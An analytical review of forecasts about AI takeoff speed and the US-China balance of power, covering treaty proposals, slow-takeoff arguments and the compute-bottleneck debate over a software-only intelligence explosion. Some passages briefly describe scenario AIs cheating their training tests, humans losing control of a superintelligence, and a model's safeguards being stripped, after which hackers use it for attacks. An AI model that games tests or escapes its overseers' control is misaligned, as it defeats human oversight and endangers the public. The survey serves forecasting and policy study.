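*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt. A coalition, also led by the United States and China, would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could proceed safely. A halt would avoid the huge growth in compute, so less would be available to fuel a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project concedes that a halt might turn out to be the better plan, though it expects one to collapse within a decade or so.

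### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

Critics of *AI 2040* in 2026 mostly doubted that its proposal was politically feasible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that fear of a common danger doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Washington would probably reject a deal because of those concessions, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

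Alexander's own explanation for why China would agree supports Friedman's point. He writes that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would favour it. The tie would be incomplete, since the United States keeps a larger share of compute than China under Plan A. But an American president would still have to give up a lead in algorithms that, according to the theory in *AI 2027*, could give the United States control of the world.

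The scenario's other plans also give reason to doubt Plan A. In Plans B and C, as Hamamoto describes them, talks break down because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, whereas in Plan A it lets them in. The team can defend this as a recommendation for what America should do, but the obstacle is the same in every version, and the low probability the team gives Plan A suggests they know this.

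The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, is more hostile to AI arms control in general. NIPP (2026) argues that treaties which count and cap weapons don't suit a general-purpose technology, and that China gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. The first objection has limited force against Plan A, which regulates chips and data centres, not the number of AI weapons. The second is harder to dismiss, and whether it holds depends on whether inspections would catch China if it kept accelerating.

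*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan's agreement has no decision procedures, which could be crucial when one government thinks a new model is safe and the other doesn't. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that the scenario assumes politicians will already see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, and asks why the American government wouldn't then take over the AI companies.

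Since publication, the team has become more open to the United States acting alone at first. In August 2026 it suggested that the country might regulate its own companies and seek an agreement later. It argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer American algorithms to steal. Nobody knows how large that effect would be, and it would shrink as Chinese research became more independent.

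The timetable in *AI 2040* also now looks too slow. The two governments reach their deal in 2029, a year before the first superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that milestone in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. On their forecast, the deal would come about two years after the milestone, and with a one-year takeoff, superintelligence would probably arrive before the treaty. Lifland and colleagues therefore call for an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement.

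## Slower takeoff: scenarios in which production and adoption set the pace

In *AI 2040*, a treaty slows takeoff. Other writers expect AI to turn into power slowly even without a treaty, because laboratories, factories and large organisations can't move as fast as software. In some of their accounts, one side still becomes militarily dominant, but which side does so depends more on chip factories and robots than on algorithms.

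### What intelligence can't speed up

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the best-known case for a slower takeoff in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He still thought that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could exist as early as 2026, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in the following five to ten years.

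An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei thinks intelligence will have the same problem once it is plentiful, because other things will limit progress:

- Cells grow and machines wear out at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
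- Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in intelligence lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments change slowly.
- Physics sets absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip.

He expects these limits to constrain AI most at first, because AI could loosen most of them over time, for example by inventing faster experiments or designing a better particle accelerator. He also thinks AI will probably be used to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the smarter AI would face the same limits.

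Biology is Amodei's main example. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Scientists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use a system called CRISPR to defend themselves, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that talent was the main constraint and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

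He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year. A line of research needs a minimum number of experiments in sequence, and each takes a minimum time. More AI lets more lines of research run at once but doesn't make any one of them much shorter.

This matters a lot for a short lead, because a tenfold speedup averaged over a decade may not show up in the first six months. Suppose a new missile needs four consecutive six-month rounds of testing. A country with brilliant AI could develop a thousand other weapons at the same time, but after six months none of them would be ready.

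Over longer periods, Amodei's estimate is close to that of Aschenbrenner, who expects a century of military progress in under a decade. If biology is a fair guide to weapons, a two-year lead would be worth about 20 years of technology on either view. The comparison is rough, because weapons don't need clinical trials but do need a lot of hardware. Still, Amodei's tenfold speedup doesn't depend on AI rapidly becoming vastly superhuman, so a long lead would have military value even if that doesn't happen.

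### The coalition strategy

The two men also recommend similar policies. Amodei proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that secures the supply of AI chips, builds quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that support it. He hopes the remaining rivals would eventually be better off joining than competing. Aschenbrenner wants America and its allies to get well ahead and then offer China a deal.

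Amodei calls this plan his current guess and expects it to be very difficult. He hopes the coalition can turn even a temporary advantage into a lasting one, which seems to be the weakest part of the plan. The slower AI turns into military power, the longer China has to catch up before the coalition achieves military superiority. The plan therefore depends on denying China chips for many years. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, rejects the whole strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that it is against America's security interests.

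By June 2026, Amodei was making stronger claims about military power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that AI is likely to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. A country with 100 million AI geniuses could put 10 million to work on strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on weapons research. He suggests that fighting such a country while three years behind in AI could be like sending medieval swordsmen against Second World War Marines.

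That comparison requires a much bigger speedup than the one he gave for biology. A tenfold speedup for three years gives 30 years of progress, roughly the gap Aschenbrenner saw in the Gulf War. The end of the Middle Ages and the Second World War are about 450 years apart, so covering that gap in three years would require a 150-fold speedup. Technology advanced slowly for much of that time, but even if the gap amounts to only 150 years of progress at the modern pace, the speedup would have to be 50-fold. Amodei may have raised his estimate since 2024, but he doesn't calculate one in the new essay.

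His company published its own account of the rivalry a month earlier. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying American models could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

In the paper's less favourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones in 2028, and China adopts AI faster across its economy and armed forces. The balance of power shifts towards China even though America still has the best models. This usefully corrects forecasts that count only the lead in AI. But Anthropic also says that a government could start using a new model for targeting, hacking or controlling drone swarms in "weeks, not years". If that were true of most military uses, faster adoption would gain China only a few weeks.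 The claim is plausible for software that runs on existing drones, but much less so for equipment that has to be manufactured.

### A story in which speed decides who wins

Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute and security supplements to *AI 2027*, later wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario in which the speed of takeoff determines which country comes out ahead. He spent only three days on it and warns that he didn't research it well, but it is still valuable because it follows a faster and a slower takeoff from the same starting point.

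By 2032 in the scenario, China has 200 million robots and the United States has 40 million, but American companies have more computing power. AI fully automates coding at the start of 2033, and the scenario then branches.

In the fast branch, the leading American company's AI helps invent algorithms that learn from about a thousandth as much data. The company reaches superintelligence by the end of the summer, even after pausing for a month or two to work on making the AI love humans. Chinese spies can pass on the code, but China can't quickly repeat a training run that took more than six months and huge amounts of user data. America wins the race and then loses control of its AI. This branch has almost nothing about military force because China never has a chance to respond.

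In the slow branch, AI improves by learning on the job, so each country's progress depends on how widely it uses AI. China has more researchers and robots, and its chip factories have caught up. By 2034, the equivalent of one H100 chip costs an American company $2,500 and a Chinese company $500. China therefore gets about twice as many chips, even though America spends two to three times as much on them.

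When the United States realises it is losing, it starts to sabotage Chinese AI companies more openly. China retaliates by blockading Taiwan, which cuts America's supply of new chips by 40%. China reaches superintelligence in June 2035, with America about four months behind. The Chinese AI then takes charge of nearly a billion robots and doubles China's robots, drones and computing power every month. By the end of the year it has built air defences that can stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders.

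In the slow branch, China needs years of factory building to get ahead. The pace picks up only in the last few months, when China's four-month lead is enough to settle the conflict.

In a footnote, Dean explains why China's AI stays loyal in the scenarios and America's doesn't. A fast takeoff favours America, which starts with more compute, but leaves little time to make AI safe. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up on chips and use its larger workforce, and gives everyone more time to learn to control AI. He doesn't think China is naturally better at controlling AI.

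The Chinese victory depends heavily on chipmaking. In the story, China makes a tenth as much AI computing power as the West in 2025 and half as much by early 2031, after adjusting for quality. The actual gap may be widening. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The analysis compares only two companies, but its trend is the opposite of the one in the story. After talking to experts, Dean also concluded that China would probably take longer to master lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips.

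One reader doubted that China's abundant electricity would matter much, estimating that running a $20,000 chip on solar power in Texas would take about $500 of panels and $3,600 of batteries, which anyone can buy. Another replied that the United States often doesn't let people build power plants where they are needed, a political problem that cheap panels don't solve.

One reader raised a more serious objection, arguing that America might not have to surrender because it could use its own superhuman AI to design cheap weapons that get around missile defences. It could also hide a nuclear bomb in a shipping container and dock it near Beijing. China would need a defence against every such weapon, so even a huge industrial lead might produce a standoff instead of a victory.

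### How fast factories multiply

*A history of the future, 2025-2040* (2025), by the blogger L Rudolf L, has a slower takeoff than either of Dean's branches. In 2028 Anthropic builds AIs that are superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research, but no intelligence explosion follows, because their experiments need too much compute and they aren't much better than people at choosing what to try. In the early 2030s humans still make the real strategic decisions in companies and governments.

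In Rudolf's story, AI keeps getting smarter at an unprecedented rate, but hardly anyone notices, because "basically nothing is bottlenecked by raw intelligence anymore". On that view, a country whose AI is six months ahead may get very little from that lead.

The scenario is less helpful on war. The US government refuses to let Anthropic's safety methods reach Chinese companies in 2027, so the rivalry appears early. But one reader, who described the later world as led by the United States and China, found no mention of nuclear war.

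In the comments, one reader thought Rudolf had the robot economy doubling about once a year for decades, and expected much faster growth within a year or two of superintelligence. A Tesla factory took about a year to build and produces roughly its own weight in a year, so yearly doubling needs little new technology. Grass and algae double in a week or less, which suggests that physics allows much faster doubling.

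As with Aschenbrenner's robot factories, a head start is worth more the faster production grows. If two countries start with equal industries and grow at the same rate, the leader's advantage is

ratio of output = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Leader's output after a four-month head start |
| --- | --- |
| One year | 1.3 times the rival's |
| One month | 16 times |
| One week | More than 100,000 times |

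Dean gives China five times as many robots as America in 2032. To make up for that by starting first, America would need a head start of about 2.3 doublings, which is 2.3 years if robots double every year but only about ten weeks if they double every month. The faster the growth, the more easily a country that starts first can overtake one with more factories. This is probably the main reason slow scenarios favour China more than fast ones do.

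### Scenarios in which no country pulls ahead

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* to help governments plan for several futures. The paper has five scenarios, each with two endings. It sorts the scenarios by whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor controls the best AI or many actors compete.

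In the Plateau scenario, progress is gradual and many groups have good AI. Companies run out of high-quality training data, and AIs learn to cheat the tests used to train them. By early 2027, defence analysts have decided that AI won't give anyone a decisive military advantage. America and China keep investing in cyberattacks, but as one priority among many.

One ending is peaceful, with cheap AI in everyday use by 2029. In the other, a last large training run succeeds and an open model matches the result within four months. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the model's safeguards. Uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of ransomware and other attacks. NATO expands its cyber defences, and America, China and the EU ban the publication of large models. Power moves from governments to criminals, and neither America nor China gains on the other.

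In Big AI, a few companies come to dominate. AI agents are very capable but still need human supervision, and access to compute determines who can build them. China falls behind because it lacks good chips, and Europe's governments disagree with each other. The United States appears to win, but in one of the endings the companies may become too powerful for any government to challenge. A country could then lead in AI without its government being able to command the technology for a war.

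The Centre for Future Generations stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025, and Plateau, in which progress stalls by late 2026, now looks unlikely. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners a model that could find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic reports that the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The political possibilities in Plateau don't depend on progress stalling. Open models could still spread dangerous abilities to everyone, and companies could still become hard for governments to control.

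### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the idea of takeoff more thoroughly than any of these scenarios. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. According to Aalborg University's summary, they expect AI to change society gradually over decades and think existing institutions are enough to keep it under human control.

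Their main argument separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which takeoff forecasts often treat as one step. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, uses law firms as an example. Training a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. A breakthrough in invention does little to speed up diffusion. In his slides, Narayanan also divides diffusion into two stages. Individuals try a product early on, and people later change how they work to suit it.

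An army would have to go through the same steps. Someone has to turn a model that can plan a drone attack into a system that works with real drones. Some units then try it, and eventually the army changes its training and tactics. Suppose America has the model six months before China but takes five years over the remaining steps, while China takes four. China then has the improved force six months before America does. If adoption takes years, small differences in how quickly two armies adapt can easily outweigh a lead of months in AI.

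The strongest evidence for this view is that organisations take a long time to make good use of AI, even though they can get access to it almost instantly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) makes this point in reply to people who think AI is spreading unusually fast.

But adoption may not stay slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't put AI in the same class as earlier inventions. A sufficiently capable AI might redesign a factory to make better use of itself, which electricity couldn't do. A government that feared defeat might also remove many of the usual obstacles to adoption, as the US and Chinese governments do in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*, though it would still have to wait for machines to be made and facilities to be built.

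In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the two camps struggle to find middle ground because they have fundamentally different assumptions about how technology changes society. The *AI 2027* team thinks a capable enough AI can overcome most barriers to its own use, while Narayanan and Kapoor think those barriers largely determine what a capability is worth. New benchmark results can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that AI is getting much better. Evidence about how quickly companies and armies change would be more useful.

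### What decides the balance

| Text | What matters most | Who gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027* | Speed of AI research and stolen models | America or the AIs |
| Amodei | Chips and the size of the coalition | Democracies, if they cooperate |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast | Compute at the start | America, then its AI |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow | Chip factories, robots and wide use of AI | China |
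| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau | Cyber defence and open models | Nobody, or hackers |
| Centre for Future Generations, Big AI | Access to compute | A few companies |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | How well institutions adopt AI | Whoever adapts best |

An industrial advantage is harder to lose quickly than a lead in AI models, because a rival can't steal a chip industry or a hundred million robots the way China steals a model in *AI 2027*. It is also harder to hide. A rival can count power plants and factories in satellite images years before they produce a decisive force, so it has time to build its own, negotiate or form alliances.

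Visible growth can still be dangerous, because a country that sees itself falling behind has time to plan an attack. In Dean's slow branch, the United States turns to open sabotage when it expects to lose, months before China has superintelligence. Slow growth also gives trade restrictions more time to work. Over a decade, a ban on chip exports could determine which country has enough compute to run a robot economy.

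## Whether software alone could produce the acceleration

A ban on chip exports matters much less if AI can improve quickly on the chips a country already has. The fastest scenarios depend on such improvement. In *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, automated researchers improve AI software, and each gain speeds up the next, even with compute fixed. Critics mostly accept that automated researchers would speed up software progress for a while, but doubt that progress would keep accelerating without more compute.

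### Why progress would accelerate or fade

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the mechanism with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last. If the number of papers triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the number grows by half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then accelerates, because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work. If this calculation is taken literally, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, progress would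 slow at some physical limit, and nobody knows how far away that is.

Eth and Davidson summarise this with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Making AI smarter counts as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as running twice as many copies. Once AI does all the research, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

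times as long as the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 they get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. In the toy example, r is about 0.63 when the papers triple and 1.7 when they grow by half.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, so software improves 32-fold in about ten weeks. With an r of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the same improvement takes ten months. Eth and Davidson think AI progress in this slower case might still match its current yearly pace from software and hardware combined. A country a few months ahead could gain a good deal from automated research even if r is below 1 and its progress slows.

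### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, though counting degrees is a crude measure of research.

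Most of their other figures come from Epoch AI:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

The chess figure has the best data. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts r for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. Each of the other estimates in the table relies on a single average rate of improvement. The computer vision estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, and it measures how much compute developers need to train a model, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much they need to run one.

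Eth and Davidson raise these estimates to roughly 1 to 4, because the estimates leave out some improvements made after training and most gains in what AI can do. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute, which automated researchers in this scenario wouldn't have.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for *AI 2027* implies a quantity similar to r, though they don't use r itself. Between the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent AI researcher, the total amount of research ever done grows 2.25-fold and the pace of research grows tenfold, or about 2.8 doublings of pace for each doubling of total research. Between the superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence, the figure is about 1.7. These figures seem to be near or above the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed compute, but the comparison is rough because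 the pace of research isn't quite the same as software efficiency.

### The compute objection

Some of the strongest criticism comes from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize. They argue that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need compute.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and each experiment needs one researcher. Hiring another 900 people wouldn't let it run any more experiments. Economists call such inputs complements. If the new researchers could work out by reasoning alone what the experiments would have shown, labour and compute would be substitutes.

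Most pairs of inputs are somewhere in between. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace the other. An elasticity of 2 means that when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies use 2% more compute per worker. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

Davidson sets out the standard formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If K is compute, L is research labour and the two have equal weight, then

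pace of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity = 1/(1 − ρ)

With K fixed at 1, extra labour speeds up research by these factors:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | No ceiling |

Ten times as much labour gives fairly similar results in every row. But the millionfold increase Aschenbrenner expects makes research either 6 or 250,000 times faster, depending on a number nobody has measured well.

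In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett cite an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of about 0.7 in American manufacturing. They think the same elasticity in AI research would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Under the formula, an elasticity of 0.7 would limit research to less than six times its present pace, barely above the multiplier of 5 that *AI 2027* gives its first superhuman coder. Reaching the scenario's final multiplier of 2,000 would require an elasticity above about 0.92.

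They admit that the evidence for AI research is poor. Part of their case is that compute for experiments and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the added compute helps produce the efficiency gains. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu added that most new methods come from companies with many chips, and that several of the most important ones were ways to use hardware better. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, let developers do more of their training in parallel.

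The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that this is compatible with the inputs being complements, since either one can be scarce. A badly run company can waste its chips, but even brilliant leadership won't get a company very far if it has too few of them.

Erdil raises a more damaging objection to the surveys behind *AI 2027*. Researchers told Kokotajlo how much slower they would work with a small fraction of their compute, but a researcher who loses chips can still learn from colleagues who have kept theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when researchers across a whole industry have 30 times less compute, so intuitions about it may be badly wrong.

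Besiroglu conceded that if AGI arrived in 2027, a software-only acceleration would be quite likely, because compute wouldn't have grown very much by then and a lot of the progress must have come from software. Someone who rejects the start date in *AI 2027* can therefore more easily reject its takeoff.

### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could examine how far companies substituted compute for labor.

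They got two contradictory estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. When they measured compute in arithmetic operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they measured it by how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

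The difference comes from the growth of the models. Computing operations became far cheaper, and companies bought enormous numbers of them. But the largest training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true share changed much, the near-frontier result could be badly wrong. For the 2.58 estimate, they did not account for better algorithms letting each chip do more research, which made the effective price of compute fall faster than they had assumed. Correcting for this, assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months, lowers the estimate to about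 0.89, which is just below the threshold, with a margin of error that includes 1.

Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, a software-only acceleration requires research to get easier as software improves. In that case, human researchers would eventually have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Whitfill later applied the same concern to the returns parameter, r. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the contribution to research at leading AI companies. Holding compute fixed would then remove two-thirds of the effect of growing inputs, even with an elasticity of exactly 1, where there is no hard ceiling. They therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1.

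The estimate for OpenAI since late 2022 uses yearly growth of threefold in software efficiency, 3.7-fold in compute and 2.3-fold in staff, which gives an r of about 0.96 before the correction and 0.32 after it. Threefold may be too low, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. Tenfold growth would raise the corrected r to about 0.67, and it would pass 1 only near the top of the range.

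The correction assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. If a twofold gain in efficiency also lets a company run twice as many useful experiments, the number of experiments grows with the number of researchers, and there is no reason to divide by three. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to keep growing in size as the largest models do.

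### How much past progress depended on scale

Some of the best evidence that efficiency gains from better algorithms depend on the scale of training comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses. The paper's experiments compare transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models. On a small training run of 10^15 operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result. On a run 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. The paper extrapolates to a total improvement of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations, its estimate of the frontier of training compute in 2024–25, based on a long-run trend.

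Most of that improvement came from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scales. So software progress may have looked fast partly because companies kept increasing compute, which made a few old discoveries more valuable each year. With compute fixed, that source of progress would stop.

New methods of this kind would also be harder to find, because a small experiment might not show how valuable they are. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a central question for the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

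The study's obvious weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its largest training runs used about 10^18 operations, and the 20,000-fold figure extends the trend five orders of magnitude beyond that. The study also largely leaves out improvements in training data, which may explain much of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if nearly all progress depends on scale.

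Better data can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, learned from the outputs of a larger model and kept 97% of that model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But copying a stronger model probably helps a country catch up more than it helps the leader move ahead, since the leader has nothing stronger to copy.

### The replies

Davidson thinks the manufacturing comparison gives only weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, so applying their results to a millionfold increase in labour goes far beyond the range they have tested. The studies also cover only the effect of hiring more factory workers, not the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster.

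Davidson's best argument is that the low ceilings are hard to believe. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that even trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make AI software improve six times faster than it does now. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited thinking, Davidson concluded that a ceiling below 10 times the current pace is implausible, and one below 30 times is somewhat implausible. His conclusion is a judgement, like those behind the multipliers in *AI 2027*, but evidence from I-beams and washing machines seems a poor guide to a field where a clever idea can replace a month of computing.

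Companies can save compute by running smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving doesn't change whether progress accelerates. If companies can always learn what they need from models a thousand times smaller, they can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that increase happens only once. For smaller experiments to affect whether progress accelerates, AI has to keep getting better at learning from them.

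Davidson responds that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer without stopping progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer and fewer experiments of that size were possible. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed. This is a strong reply to the most pessimistic version of the objection, though growing scale could have hidden a slowdown by making older methods more valuable.

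Aschenbrenner suggests, as do Kokotajlo and Lifland, that automated researchers could also waste fewer experiments by choosing them better. Or they could work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and software tools around a finished model. Davidson points out that progress can continue if just one of these routes avoids the bottleneck.

Long training runs are a separate obstacle, but Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still train the new model with ten times as much effective compute. Because each run would be shorter than the last, training time would delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

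Unlimited compute wouldn't remove every constraint either. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second factory can always produce as much as the first, but a second research team may make the same discoveries. Some discoveries also have to come before others. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

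Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software improves by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the same gain from automated researchers. So Davidson, though a careful defender of a software-only acceleration, thinks Aschenbrenner's takeoff probably wouldn't happen on fixed compute.

Newer theoretical work has clarified the question more than answered it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data and the compute needed to train and run AI as additional possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI that can take over more research tasks as it improves, instead of only running in more copies, but leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments.

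Ho and Whitfill want companies to run experiments, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Besiroglu says some AI companies already have several teams with different amounts of compute and staff, so useful evidence may exist, but as far as he knows nobody has published it.

### Two kinds of bottleneck

Even if software can accelerate without more chips, the economy and the armed forces may not accelerate with it. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that bottlenecks on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories, could keep even a superintelligence from changing the economy quickly. He separates these from bottlenecks on AI progress, such as compute, which could keep AI from becoming superintelligent quickly.

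If bottlenecks tightly constrain both AI progress and automation, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including some chip factories, and uses the new chips to improve again. Takeoff then lasts decades. *AI 2027* accepts the bottlenecks on automation but argues that AI can largely get around the ones on AI progress, which would lead to a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world.

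Alexander concedes to the sceptics that better use of compute may require researchers who are smarter than people, in which case no explosion could begin at human level. But he argues that many small gains are available earlier, such as having the same researchers think faster, and that each gain would make the next one easier.

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to spread through the economy before it transforms research. They argue that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, and that companies would earn more by selling it for that other work. If they are right, rivals would see the change coming, and military power would grow along with industry. In Alexander's scenario, a government could have superintelligence before its rival saw any sign of it outside a few data centres, but it would still have the same weapons as before.

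### AI 2027 with a limit on research speed

The compute objection can be tested on the numbers in *AI 2027*, though Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't run this test themselves. Their central estimates are that humans alone would take 4, 19 and 95 years to cross the three gaps between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The test uses these estimates and assumes that the research multiplier rises as in their forecast until it reaches a limit, then stays there.

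With a limit of 25, the first gap still takes 0.4 years, the second takes 19 / 25 = 0.76 years and the third takes 95 / 25 = 3.8 years, so superintelligence arrives about five years after the superhuman coder. With a limit of 10, the gaps take about 0.5, 1.9 and 9.5 years, or about twelve years in total.

The last column of the table shows how much work the leader does in the final four months before superintelligence, measured in years of human research. A rival four months behind would still have that much work left to do when the leader reached superintelligence.

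| Highest multiplier | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Value of a four-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 (as forecast) | 10 months | 110 years |
| 250 | 13 months | 83 years |
| 100 | 20 months | 33 years |
| 25 | 5 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 12 years | 3 years |

A limit of 250 has little effect, but a limit of 25 makes takeoff about six times as long and removes more than 90% of the value of a short lead. The superhuman AI researcher would still arrive within five months, so the first part of the takeoff would look the same under either limit. Governments that saw AI research speed up dramatically couldn't tell from that alone whether they had five months left or more than four years.

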